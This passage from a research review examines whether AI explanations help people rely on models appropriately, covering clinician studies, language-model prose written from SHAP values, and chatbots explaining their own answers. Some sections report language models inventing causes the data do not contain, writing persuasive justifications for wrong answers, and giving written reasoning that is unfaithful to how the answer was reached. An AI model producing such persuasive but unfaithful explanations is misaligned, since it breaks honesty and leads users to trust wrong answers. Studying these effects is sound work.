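The tasks also differed. Participants reading the chest X-rays only had to say whether the AI's suggested finding was present, which may have encouraged them to look for evidence that it was. The radiologists working with GPT-4 had to name a disease themselves, so GPT-4 could help by mentioning a condition they had not thought of. Its reasons might then remind them what the condition looks like.

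All of the experiments on written explanations and on boxes reported results separately for right and wrong advice, so these differences can be seen. But none recorded a diagnosis before the advice appeared, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. A clearer test would have specialists and non-specialists commit to an answer, then show them the same diagnoses, some right and some wrong, with and without the same reasoning.

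### One explanation, different clinicians

Averages may also hide opposite effects on different people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate by eye how far along a pregnancy was from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images without help, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images the model had learned from, much as a clinician might say a fetus looks like others she has seen at 30 weeks.

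Clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but this further improvement was not significant. The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so most clinicians would have done better to copy its estimate.

Clinicians reacted very differently to the explanations. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing them and on 98% afterwards. Another went from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with the model every time in both stages. Some became more accurate with explanations and others less. Those who later rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (the correlation between rating and change in error was −0.74).

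Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. But with ten people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be significant, so they could have missed a useful predictor. Some of the changes may also have come from chance, or from practice, since everyone went through the stages in the same order. One clinician's swing from 49% to 98% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due to having seen more of the model's estimates by then. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yu and colleagues in which clinicians also differed in how they responded to AI predictions, with no clear predictor such as years of experience.

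If these differences are real, a hospital can't rely on an average result to choose an explanation for all its staff. It could test the explanations with each clinician, using past cases with known diagnoses, and turn them off for clinicians who do worse with them. It would need many cases per clinician, particularly ones where the model was wrong.

### Explanations and clinicians' trust

The ultrasound explanations did not make clinicians trust the model more. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but neither change was significant. The clinicians became slightly more confident in their own estimates. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some lost trust because the model's explanations didn't match how they judged the images themselves.

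Earlier research was mixed too. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024), Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues screened 778 articles and found ten that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, particularly when the explanations were clear, concise and relevant to practice. Three found no significant effect. In the other two, trust could rise or fall depending on how complex and coherent the explanation was. The reviewers rated the risk of bias in every study as moderate or worse.

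Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies, seven of which involved medical images. Four of those seven found that explanations were associated with higher trust. Some of this evidence is little more than opinion, such as a survey that asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations increased their trust, and an online study in which 70% of pathologists agreed that their trust had risen. Another study used the confidence of 13 radiologists as a proxy for trust and found no effect. The reviewers stress that more trust is not always better. They searched for articles in March 2023, so their conclusions do not cover the newer experiments on written explanations.

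*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent review, reached a similar conclusion about explanations in general. It covered 140 studies published up to October 2025, of which 53 included explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty. Of those 53, 38 reported that such features made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate, and 22 found that some formats added mental effort or caused over-reliance. These counts add up to 60, so at least seven studies must have found both.

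In that review, 57 studies measured trust, and 41 of them relied mainly on clinicians' own reports. Such reports can miss changes in behaviour. Among the 220 physicians who read chest X-rays with either boxes or typical examples, the two groups' ratings of how useful the advice was did not differ significantly, but those with boxes were quicker to follow it, including when it was wrong.

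## Language models that turn explanation charts into prose

SHAP values are hard to read without training, so some developers have a language model rewrite them as a few sentences. Unlike TalkToModel's users, the reader gets a fixed text and can't use it to question the model being explained. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed such texts to 128 people, who felt they understood the models better and trusted their predictions more.

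In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used two language models in place of human readers to test whether prose written from explanation charts helps with a task. The texts did not significantly improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they made the models worse at noticing abnormal inputs. Because no people took part, the results can only suggest how a human reader might respond.

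### From SHAP values to a paragraph

A program puts the SHAP values into a prompt with the prediction and some background, often including the predictive model's overall accuracy, and a language model writes the text. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested a set-up of this kind. Lukassen and colleagues asked the language model to tell a lay reader why the predictive model made its forecast and how much confidence to place in it, using at most six bullet points and 200 words. Truss and colleagues supplied a picture of the chart, so their language model also had to read the chart correctly.

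The invented loan application, with the same SHAP values as before, shows what can go wrong.

| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | No missed payments | +0.25 |
| Loan amount | £12,000 | −0.10 |
| Income | £31,000 | −0.05 |

From these values, a language model might write:

> The model scored this application 0.70, compared with an average of 0.60. The applicant's lack of missed payments raised the score by 0.25. The £12,000 loan lowered it by 0.10, and her income of £31,000 lowered it by 0.05.

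Or it might write:

> The model gave this application 0.70, compared with an average of 0.60. The applicant has never missed a payment, which shows that she manages money carefully, and this raised the score by 0.25. The £12,000 loan lowered it by 0.10 because the repayments would leave her little to spare, and her income of £31,000 lowered it by 0.05.

The first paragraph is faithful to the SHAP values, but the second adds two causes that they don't contain. The SHAP values show how far credit history moved the score but not why, and the model has no figure for how much money the applicant would have left each month. A loan officer would probably prefer the second paragraph because it gives the reasons she herself would give.

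Automatic checks can miss this kind of addition. The checking procedure in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* compares ranks, signs and values with the SHAP input, and the second paragraph has all of these right.

In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, their model forecast a French household's electricity use for one week in November 2009 at 175 kilowatt-hours (kWh), close to its base value of 177. The time of year had raised the forecast by 24.0, and consumption six weeks and one week earlier had lowered it by 13.5 and 11.8. GPT-4o's text reported these numbers correctly but described seasonal factors as raising the forecast "slightly", although they had the largest effect.

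The prompt had asked for a judgement about confidence, and the text ended by telling the reader, "You can reasonably trust the prediction", and suggesting a margin of 25 kWh either way. The household used 208 kWh, 33 kWh more than the forecast. SHAP values don't show whether a forecast is right, so GPT-4o had to base this advice on the model's average error over all the test weeks.

### High marks for the writing

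Researchers have mostly judged these texts by their quality. In an earlier study, Lukassen and colleagues had language models grade 660 of them for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility, and the grades ranged from 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5. *NEURON* (2026) describes a system for explaining clinical predictions. Its written explanations scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect what people want from an explanation, compared with 0.558 for the raw SHAP values. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) presents a software package that adds GPT-written text to SHAP output, and reports a preliminary test of whether users found the result easier to understand.

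None of these scores measures whether a reader does anything better. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Martens and colleagues that offers some evidence on this. General users found stories written from SHAP values more convincing than the values alone in 93% of cases. They also did much better on an objective test of how the model had reasoned. However, the stories did not affect whether users' decisions agreed with the model's. People may therefore learn about the model's reasoning from the prose without using what they learn when they decide.

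### What 128 readers reported

Truss and colleagues recruited participants online in August 2026. Each saw seven charts about job prediction, credit risk, heart attacks, bicycle rental, mortality, manufacturing quality and faulty circuit boards. They went through all seven twice, once with the chart alone and once with an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol underneath. Half saw the explanations on the first pass and half on the second. After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

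| | Chart alone | Chart and text | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 (0.27 to 0.43) |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.33) |

Both averages rose in all seven scenarios. An earlier run with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o gave similar gains, of 0.43 and 0.30. But with the text, about a quarter of the 128 participants rated their understanding lower, and a fifth rated their trust lower.

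The trust result is less certain than the table suggests. People who see the same chart with and without an explanation can guess what the researchers are comparing, and may adjust their ratings to match. Comparing only the first pass avoids this, because each person had seen just one version. In that comparison, understanding was still 0.35 higher with the text (p = 0.004), but trust was only 0.10 higher (p = 0.40).

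Truss and colleagues attribute the loss of significance to having less data. That can't be the whole reason, because the estimate also fell, and a gain of 0.26 would have been significant even with the larger margin of error. However, the lower estimate is too imprecise to rule out the full gain, and among participants who passed every attention check, the gain on the first pass was 0.28 (p = 0.055).

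Participants also may not have read much of the text. The explanation of the circuit-board chart is about 200 words long, which takes most adults most of a minute to read. The median participant spent 14.8 seconds on that page, including the time to give ratings, and 16.0 seconds on the page without the text. Yet this scenario produced the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points, and trust in its prediction rose by 0.40. Some people may have gone straight to the sentence they needed, and others may have felt better informed because an explanation was there. In the earlier run, participants spent about twice as long on that page when it had text (31.6 seconds against 14.7), so readers do not always skim.

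The same explanation included a reason for trust that was not in the chart: in the original study, heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The prompt had asked for such performance figures where they existed, and three of the seven texts included them, one of them unfavourable. The gains remained when Truss and colleagues left out those three scenarios, so the figures can't account for the overall result.

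### Does understanding produce the trust?

Truss and colleagues also asked whether people trusted the predictions more because they felt they understood the models better. They used a mediation analysis, which splits a total effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that does not.

They took each participant's average change in perceived understanding and in perceived trust. Understanding rose by 0.351 on average. They then compared participants and found that someone whose understanding rose by one point more tended to have trust rise by 0.682 points more. Multiplying the two numbers gives the indirect effect, the part of the trust gain that goes with understanding:

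$$\underbrace{0.351 \times 0.682}_{\text{indirect effect, } 0.239} + \underbrace{0.016}_{\text{direct effect}} = \underbrace{0.255}_{\text{total gain in trust}}$$

The analysis predicts that trust would rise by 0.016 for a person whose perceived understanding did not change. This direct effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.71), so nearly all the extra trust was associated with extra perceived understanding.

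This result doesn't show that understanding caused the trust, because the experiment randomised the order in which people saw the texts but could not randomise how well they felt they understood. The same result could arise if participants who liked the explanations gave higher ratings for both, or if participants who came to trust a prediction concluded that they must understand it.

The analysis also concerns whether people felt they understood, since nobody had to predict what a model would do or say what a chart meant. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand or only given them the illusion of understanding that Chromik and colleagues studied.

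### Higher trust and better-placed trust

If trust were better placed, it would be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Truss and colleagues did not compare the two, so, as with the diabetes interface, the ratings show at most that trust rose.

Three of their seven charts showed how a model behaves in general, such as how temperature affects demand for rental bicycles, rather than explaining a single prediction. Trust in "the model's prediction" rose as much for these charts as for the other four, which suggests that people were reporting a general impression of the system. Truss and colleagues recommend testing comprehension, error detection and reliance before anyone uses such texts in high-stakes settings.

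### Five tasks for two language models

Lukassen and colleagues did test for errors, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since replaced. Both models wrote the explanations and acted as judges, with instructions to behave like someone with a limited background in statistics. The forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use from its consumption in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. The researchers used 60 test weeks and collected 2,730 judgments.

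In the first two tasks, judges estimated how far off a forecast was, choosing from four ranges of error. In the third, the researchers changed the three most influential inputs, and judges said whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. In the fourth, judges estimated errors again after studying five worked examples with or without explanations. In the fifth, some of the weeks had corrupted inputs, and judges said whether a forecast was reliable. The table compares accuracy without and with the text, and the last column gives judges' average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

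| Task | Accuracy, no text | Accuracy, text | p | Confidence, no text and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 0.53 | 3.81, 3.92 |
| 2. The same, with a placebo group | 45.0% | 47.9% | 1.0 | 3.81, 3.95 |
| 3. Predict the effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 0.27 | 3.97, 4.00 |
| 4. Estimate the error after examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 0.18 | 3.57, 3.57 |
| 5. Accept normal weeks | 95.0% | 98.3% | 0.08 | 3.98, 3.99 |
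| 5. Flag corrupted weeks | 30.0% | 15.0% | 0.0003 | 3.82, 3.89 |

No gain in accuracy was significant, but this is only weak evidence that the texts are useless. In the third task, the data are compatible with any effect from slightly lowering the odds of a right answer to more than doubling them. The "no text" rows for the first two tasks describe the same set-up run twice, yet their accuracy differs by 3.3 points, which is more than the text appeared to change accuracy in either task.

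Judges may also have found it close to impossible to estimate the error from the information they were given. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 were off by between 5% and 15%. A judge who chose that range every time would have scored 48.3%, better than the real judges did in the first two tasks, with or without an explanation. The same strategy would also have beaten them in the fourth task. If judges can't do a task with the full SHAP values, a paraphrase of those values is unlikely to help.

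A more basic problem is that the judges were language models, which could read the list of nine SHAP values directly and did not need the prose. Such prose is meant for readers who find the numbers hard to interpret, and a nurse who can't read the list might gain a lot from it. Lukassen and colleagues think it plausible that the gap between quality and usefulness would be larger for people, because fluent writing sways them more easily, but that is a guess.

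### The placebo, and the claim about confidence

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives no useful information. The term comes from a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which someone asked people at a photocopier for permission to go first. The reason "because I have to make copies" gave no useful information, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, but it worked about as well as a real reason when the favour was small.

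In their second task, Lukassen and colleagues used a different kind of placebo, giving some judges a real explanation that a language model had written for another week. The text was specific, and a careful reader could have noticed that its numbers did not match the forecast. Accuracy was 45.8% with the placebo, 47.9% with the matching explanation and 45.0% with no explanation.

In the first task, adding a text explanation did not significantly increase judges' confidence (p = 0.62). Average confidence was 3.33 when judges saw only the forecast and its inputs, 3.81 when they also saw SHAP values and accuracy figures, and 3.92 with the explanation added. Only the last increase was due to the text, so the first task doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations inflated judges' confidence and that the mere presence of text caused this.

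The claim therefore depends on the second task, where the right explanation raised confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 (p = 0.0015). With the placebo, confidence was 3.90, which was not quite a significant rise (p = 0.051) but also not significantly different from confidence with the right explanation (p = 0.12). The lack of a significant difference between the two explanations doesn't establish that content is irrelevant, and the two judges responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose by 0.28 with the right explanation and 0.09 with the placebo, which looks like a response to content. GPT-4o's confidence didn't change with the right explanation and rose by 0.09 with the placebo. Confidence did not change significantly in the other three tasks, although in the fourth the judges had no explanation available when they answered.

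### Abnormal inputs that sound normal

In the fifth task, which produced the clearest result, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the record of past consumption, setting it far too low in cold months and far too high in warm ones. For a winter week, the previous week's figure became about 51 kWh, lower than any value in the data. They ran the forecasting model on the false figures, computed new SHAP values and had the language models explain the new forecasts.

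The explanations reported the SHAP values without noting any problem. Judges flagged 30% of the corrupted weeks as unreliable when they had no explanation and 15% when they had one. With an explanation, they also accepted slightly more of the normal weeks. The text made them more likely to answer "reliable" whether or not the week was corrupted, much as explanations in the loan experiment made people more likely to follow the model's advice whether it was right or wrong.

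Most of the change came from one judge, DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 55% of corrupted weeks without the text and 29% with it. GPT-4o rated almost everything reliable in both cases, flagging 5% without the text and 0.8% with it. Because the harm appeared mainly in one superseded language model, it may not appear in newer ones, and it is even less certain to appear in people.

Still, the result shows that a text can be faithful to the SHAP values and mislead readers. SHAP divides up any forecast among the model's inputs, even if those inputs are nonsense, and a language model told to explain the division may not check them. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation. This would not need a language model. In this experiment, a program that compared the previous week's consumption with the lowest and highest figures on record would have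 caught every corrupted week.

### What neither study asked of an expert

Truss and colleagues had members of the public rate charts, mostly from fields other than their own. Lukassen and colleagues' judges had no experience of household electricity beyond what they had read in training. Neither study shows whether experts who read prose written from SHAP values make better decisions or notice when the model is wrong.

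The closest evidence from human participants in these papers comes from Marusich and colleagues, who asked 320 lay people to predict strangers' incomes or students' results with advice from GPT-4o. Written explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. However, GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions and had no SHAP values to report.

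An expert might respond differently because she may recognise a wrong input, as a loan officer might spot an out-of-date income figure. But a faithful paragraph can make a wrong input sound sensible. If someone enters a patient's weight in pounds in a field meant for kilograms, the text might say that high weight raised his risk. A doctor with the patient in front of her would probably notice the mistake, but one working through a list of records might not.

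Expertise may offer less protection when the language model invents a cause. An experienced loan officer knows that careful borrowers tend to repay, so she would have no reason to object to a sentence attributing that reasoning to the credit model. She could catch the invented cause only if she knew what SHAP values can and can't show, which is knowledge of the explanation method rather than of lending.

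## Chatbots that explain their own answers

A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a diagnosis gets the answer and the reasons from the same system. Experiments on such chatbots therefore show how explanatory text affects people when there is no second system to trust or distrust.

When a chatbot explains its own answers, the effect looks much the same as in the loan and skin experiments. In an experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Participants were better at rejecting wrong answers when they had links to sources or when the explanation contradicted itself, probably because both gave them something to check.

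### More agreement, whether the answer was right or wrong

Before that experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Participants could send as many messages as they liked but could not search the web themselves. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and in nine of those the participant finally agreed with the wrong answer. Participants were about as confident in those nine answers (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as in the right answers they agreed with (5.97).

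Participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their answer in only three of 47 attempts, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight. The evidence is weak because there were so few participants, but more conversation seems to have made them more confident without often changing their answers.

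In the main experiment, participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with one fixed reply from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The reply gave either the answer alone or the answer with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The last row of the table averages the results for right and wrong answers.

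| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

When the chatbot gave no sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points (p = 0.002) and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. When it gave sources, explanations raised agreement by 6.5 and 8.7 points, respectively. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the effects of explanations on agreement with right and wrong answers. By contrast, when there was no explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10.0 points, a significant difference (p = 0.002).

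Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, participants wrote one 65% of the time if it gave only its answer, and 28% of the time if it also gave an explanation. This is worrying because the main advantage of chatbots over fixed text is that people can ask them questions.

Participants agreed with the bare answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. The differences between columns are therefore more informative than the overall level of agreement. Participants did not answer before seeing Theta's answer, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated.

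### Reasons that did not produce the answer

Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean details that support an answer, whether or not they describe how the system reached it. But nine of the 16 participants who used ChatGPT took its replies to include a more or less faithful account of how it had reached the answer, especially if the reply went step by step or cited sources. Several people with technical knowledge disagreed. One said that developers had trained ChatGPT to give answers that look like explanations because users find those most useful.

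The sceptics had good grounds. A language model writes text in small pieces, calculating each one from all the text before it. If it gives the answer first, the reasons that follow can't have produced that answer. The language model calculates them from the question and the answer already given, much as GPT-4V wrote reasons for another system's skin diagnoses.

Theta's explanations show how easily a language model can justify a wrong answer. The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each question was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph supporting each answer for all 12 questions in the pool. When there were no sources, participants gave Theta's justifications a rating of 5.52 out of seven for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

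Newer systems often write out their reasoning before they answer. The system calculates its answer partly from this text, but something the text never mentions may also affect the answer. If the doctor adds that a colleague suspects Lyme disease, the chatbot might favour that diagnosis while its written reasoning discusses only the rash. The test that Mayne and colleagues used could reveal this, because a reader of that reasoning would not expect removing the colleague's remark to change the diagnosis.

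*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites 2025 research, by Chen and colleagues among others, showing that language models are not always faithful to their written reasoning. It also cites evidence that correct reasoning is only loosely related to correct answers. Users may not see the original reasoning, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show them a summary.

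In their own experiment, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether explanations helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes 83.0% of the time when the explanation was an argument that a different language model had written afterwards, but only 56.5% of the time when it was the reasoning that the AI had written before answering. Both this result and the ratings of Theta fit Jacovi and Goldberg's point that readers can't judge faithfulness from the text, but neither shows how often a chatbot's stated reasons are unfaithful.

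### Exam problems that participants could not solve

Palod and colleagues tested people who can't check an answer for themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem. Each judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

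The researchers assigned participants at random to five groups of 25, which saw:

- the answer only;
- the answer and R1's full written reasoning;
- the answer and a summary of that reasoning;
- the answer and an argument for it, written afterwards by another language model;
- the answer and arguments both for and against it, also written afterwards.

| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary | Argument for | For and against |
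|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Difference, in points | 6.2 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 20.8 |

The one-sided argument comes closest to persuasion, because it made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. People accepted wrong answers least often when they were given arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this kind of explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

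Their figures don't support that conclusion. People told right answers from wrong ones just as well with the full reasoning, and the summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw no explanation, although according to the abstract, reasoning and one-sided arguments made people accept answers whether or not they were correct.

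"False trust", the paper's measure of the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer. With explanations, it ranged from 40.9% to 43.9%. So this measure does not show the harm either, although Palod and colleagues write that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust.

All of these differences are also uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is about seven points, even assuming every judgment is independent. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% with arguments for and against is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The rise in acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0% with the full reasoning is better supported, at a little over two standard errors.

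If the figures are roughly right, the choice between full reasoning and two-sided arguments depends on how often the AI is right. People shown both sides accepted about seven points fewer right answers and about seven points fewer wrong ones than people shown the full reasoning. These effects cancel out if the AI is right half the time, but if it is right 80% of the time, two-sided arguments would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true in medicine, where a wrong answer can lead to the wrong treatment.

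The reasoning helped people who could not solve the problems themselves, possibly because it looked worse when R1's answer was wrong. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning helpful. When they did not, they accepted 35.6%, and most of the answers were wrong. Kayser and colleagues similarly found that poor explanations helped readers of chest X-rays notice mistakes. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

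### Why 20 volunteers did better with explanations

A smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reports a large benefit. The researchers tested language models on predicting how much one member of a network trusts another, then asked 20 volunteers to make these predictions for 12 pairs of members. The volunteers saw a graph of who trusted whom and how much. If Ann trusts Ben and Ben trusts Carla, for example, they might reason that Ann would probably trust Carla to some extent. They answered each question twice, once with a language model's reasoning and once without.

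With the reasoning, accuracy rose by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%. Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether the accuracy increase is in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy.

Two differences from the other experiments could explain the result. The volunteers had the graph in front of them, so they could check whether Ann trusted Ben, whereas Palod and colleagues' participants often did not know enough physics or mathematics to check a step. The researchers also hid the language model's final answer to make volunteers read carefully. Volunteers could still work out the answer from the reasoning, but they could not accept it without reading.

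The explanations may also have taught people how to do the task. The volunteers did not previously know how to estimate trust in a network, and a worked example could show them how to follow a chain of relationships. They also saw every question twice, and the paper doesn't report the order of the two versions. If the version with reasoning tended to come second, practice would account for some of the gain.

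It is also possible that the explanations persuaded people in the usual way. Wang and colleagues did not separate cases where the reasoning led to a right answer from cases where it led to a wrong one. In a larger test on the same dataset, the three language models were right about two thirds of the time. If they did as well on these 12 questions, volunteers could have become more accurate by always following the reasoning.

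### Sources, contradictions and the chance to check

These results make sense if explanations containing claims that people can check help them catch errors. Palod and colleagues, who asked participants how familiar each problem was, provide some evidence for this. People who already knew the solution judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation, and no kind of explanation improved on that. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time judged 47.4% correctly without an explanation and 64.0% with arguments for and against the answer. The argument against may have shown them which step to examine.

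People who could not solve the problem at all gained less, rising from 46.7% to between 51.2% and 58.9%, depending on the explanation. Some of these groups must have been very small. Among people who already knew the solution, those who saw both sides did worst, at 61.5%, though this may be due to chance.

A link to a source lets people check an answer they could not have worked out themselves, but only if they open the link. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had none. People who chose to open links may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not account for all of the difference.

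Among those who opened a link, 63% still gave the wrong answer. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a chatbot can't guarantee, so links may work less well in ordinary use. Participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.08 minutes when they did not. Busy doctors may be no more willing than the participants were to spend the extra time.

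Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers included evidence against the answer. For example, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Participants accepted these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations (p = 0.002).

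The contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for three questions, so people may have rejected those answers for some other reason. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which might help the majority who missed or ignored them. But nine of the 12 wrong explanations had no contradictions, and users might take the lack of highlighting as a sign that the answer was right.

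### If the chatbot explains another model

People read the same kind of text whether a chatbot explains its own answer or another model's. Their tendency to accept an answer because it comes with reasons should therefore carry over from one case to the other, as it seems to have done in the loan experiment. The methods for catching mistakes carry over less well.

When Theta contradicted itself about Brazil, its own figures showed that its answer was wrong. If the bank's chatbot wrote in one sentence that an applicant's income raised the score and in the next that it lowered it, the chatbot would have made a mistake, but the credit model's score of 0.70 might still be sound. A loan officer who dismissed the recommendation because of the contradiction might be rejecting good advice. She should look instead at the SHAP values, which can show whether income raised or lowered the score.

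Sources are less useful to the loan officer. She can look up the population of Brazil, but not whether this applicant will repay. She can check the income figure, or read research on how income relates to repayment, and still not know whether the model has judged this applicant well. A chatbot that explains another model can therefore make the model's reasons easier to check without making its prediction any easier to check.

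A chatbot would also need to choose its arguments for and against a score more carefully. A negative SHAP value for income isn't a reason to think the score is wrong, because the model has already taken income into account. Better reasons for doubt would include an out-of-date income figure or evidence that the model often misjudges similar applicants. A chatbot that listed positive and negative SHAP values as "for" and "against" could make a one-sided case for the model look balanced.

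### What warnings achieve

Many chatbots carry a short notice saying that AI can make mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller warnings would have more effect. They showed 500 American adults the same five scripted conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. One group had only the usual notice. The other four groups first read cards about the risks of language models, with examples of bad replies. The cards described either general or health-specific risks, and for some participants they also explained how language models work.

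The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect (d = −0.45, just under half a standard deviation). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (p = 0.021). Explaining how language models work made no clear further difference (p = 0.071).

Participants who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use a language model for health information than those who saw only the notice (averages of 3.85 and 3.97, p = 0.227). In their comments, many wrote that people should verify important information, but few mentioned what they would verify or how. Confidence did rise among people who knew more about AI, although the researchers measured that knowledge with only two questions.

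Zhou and colleagues did not ask anyone to accept or reject an answer whose accuracy was known, so their results don't show whether the cards improved reliance. Someone who becomes suspicious of everything a chatbot writes may reject some good advice as well as some bad.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) measured decisions, but its simulated AI gave only a label, with no conversation or reasons. Participants classified pictures of fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI was right on 50 of 60 samples but mislabelled all ten in which one colour had a 60–40 majority, always in the same direction.

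In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of these ten samples. Students told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13%, and those told that 80% were correct misclassified 20%. Only the group told about the 20% error rate did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the later AI-assisted trials. The difference between the two informed groups was not significant, although Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors is better than emphasising accuracy.

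A general warning also reduced errors. In the second experiment, with 198 people, some read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. They misclassified about 17% of the samples that the AI got wrong, while people who had not read the warning misclassified about 30%. When participants then judged more samples of the same kind without the AI, the unwarned group still made the AI's mistake on about 28% of them, twice the rate in the warned group. The bad advice had apparently changed how some people judged the samples on their own.

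These participants could see which colour was more common, so they only had to look carefully. A warning could encourage them to do that, and it had no obvious downside because they could classify the other samples without the AI's help. People who can't check an answer might respond to the same warning by rejecting more answers of every kind, as they might if they trusted the chatbot less. If users decide before they see the AI's answer, they at least have their own judgment to compare it with.

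In the third experiment, with 243 people, participants who had the AI's help and a warning still made more errors than participants who classified the samples without AI, even though checking was easy.

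## Separating trust in the model from trust in the chatbot

Suppose the bank's chatbot writes that an applicant's missed payments raised her credit score. Missed payments should lower it. The credit model may have learned an absurd pattern from its data, or the chatbot may have got the sign of a SHAP value wrong. Either error would produce the same sentence, so the loan officer can't tell from the explanation alone which system to distrust.

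Experiments on people who use several automated aids at once suggest that an expert who finds either the model or the chatbot unreliable may distrust both. When one aid is unreliable, people often become less willing to follow the others, even if the others never fail. Those experiments did not involve chatbots. The usual trust questionnaire would not show whether distrust had spread this way, because its questions are about "the system" as a whole.

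### Four combinations and the mistakes they invite

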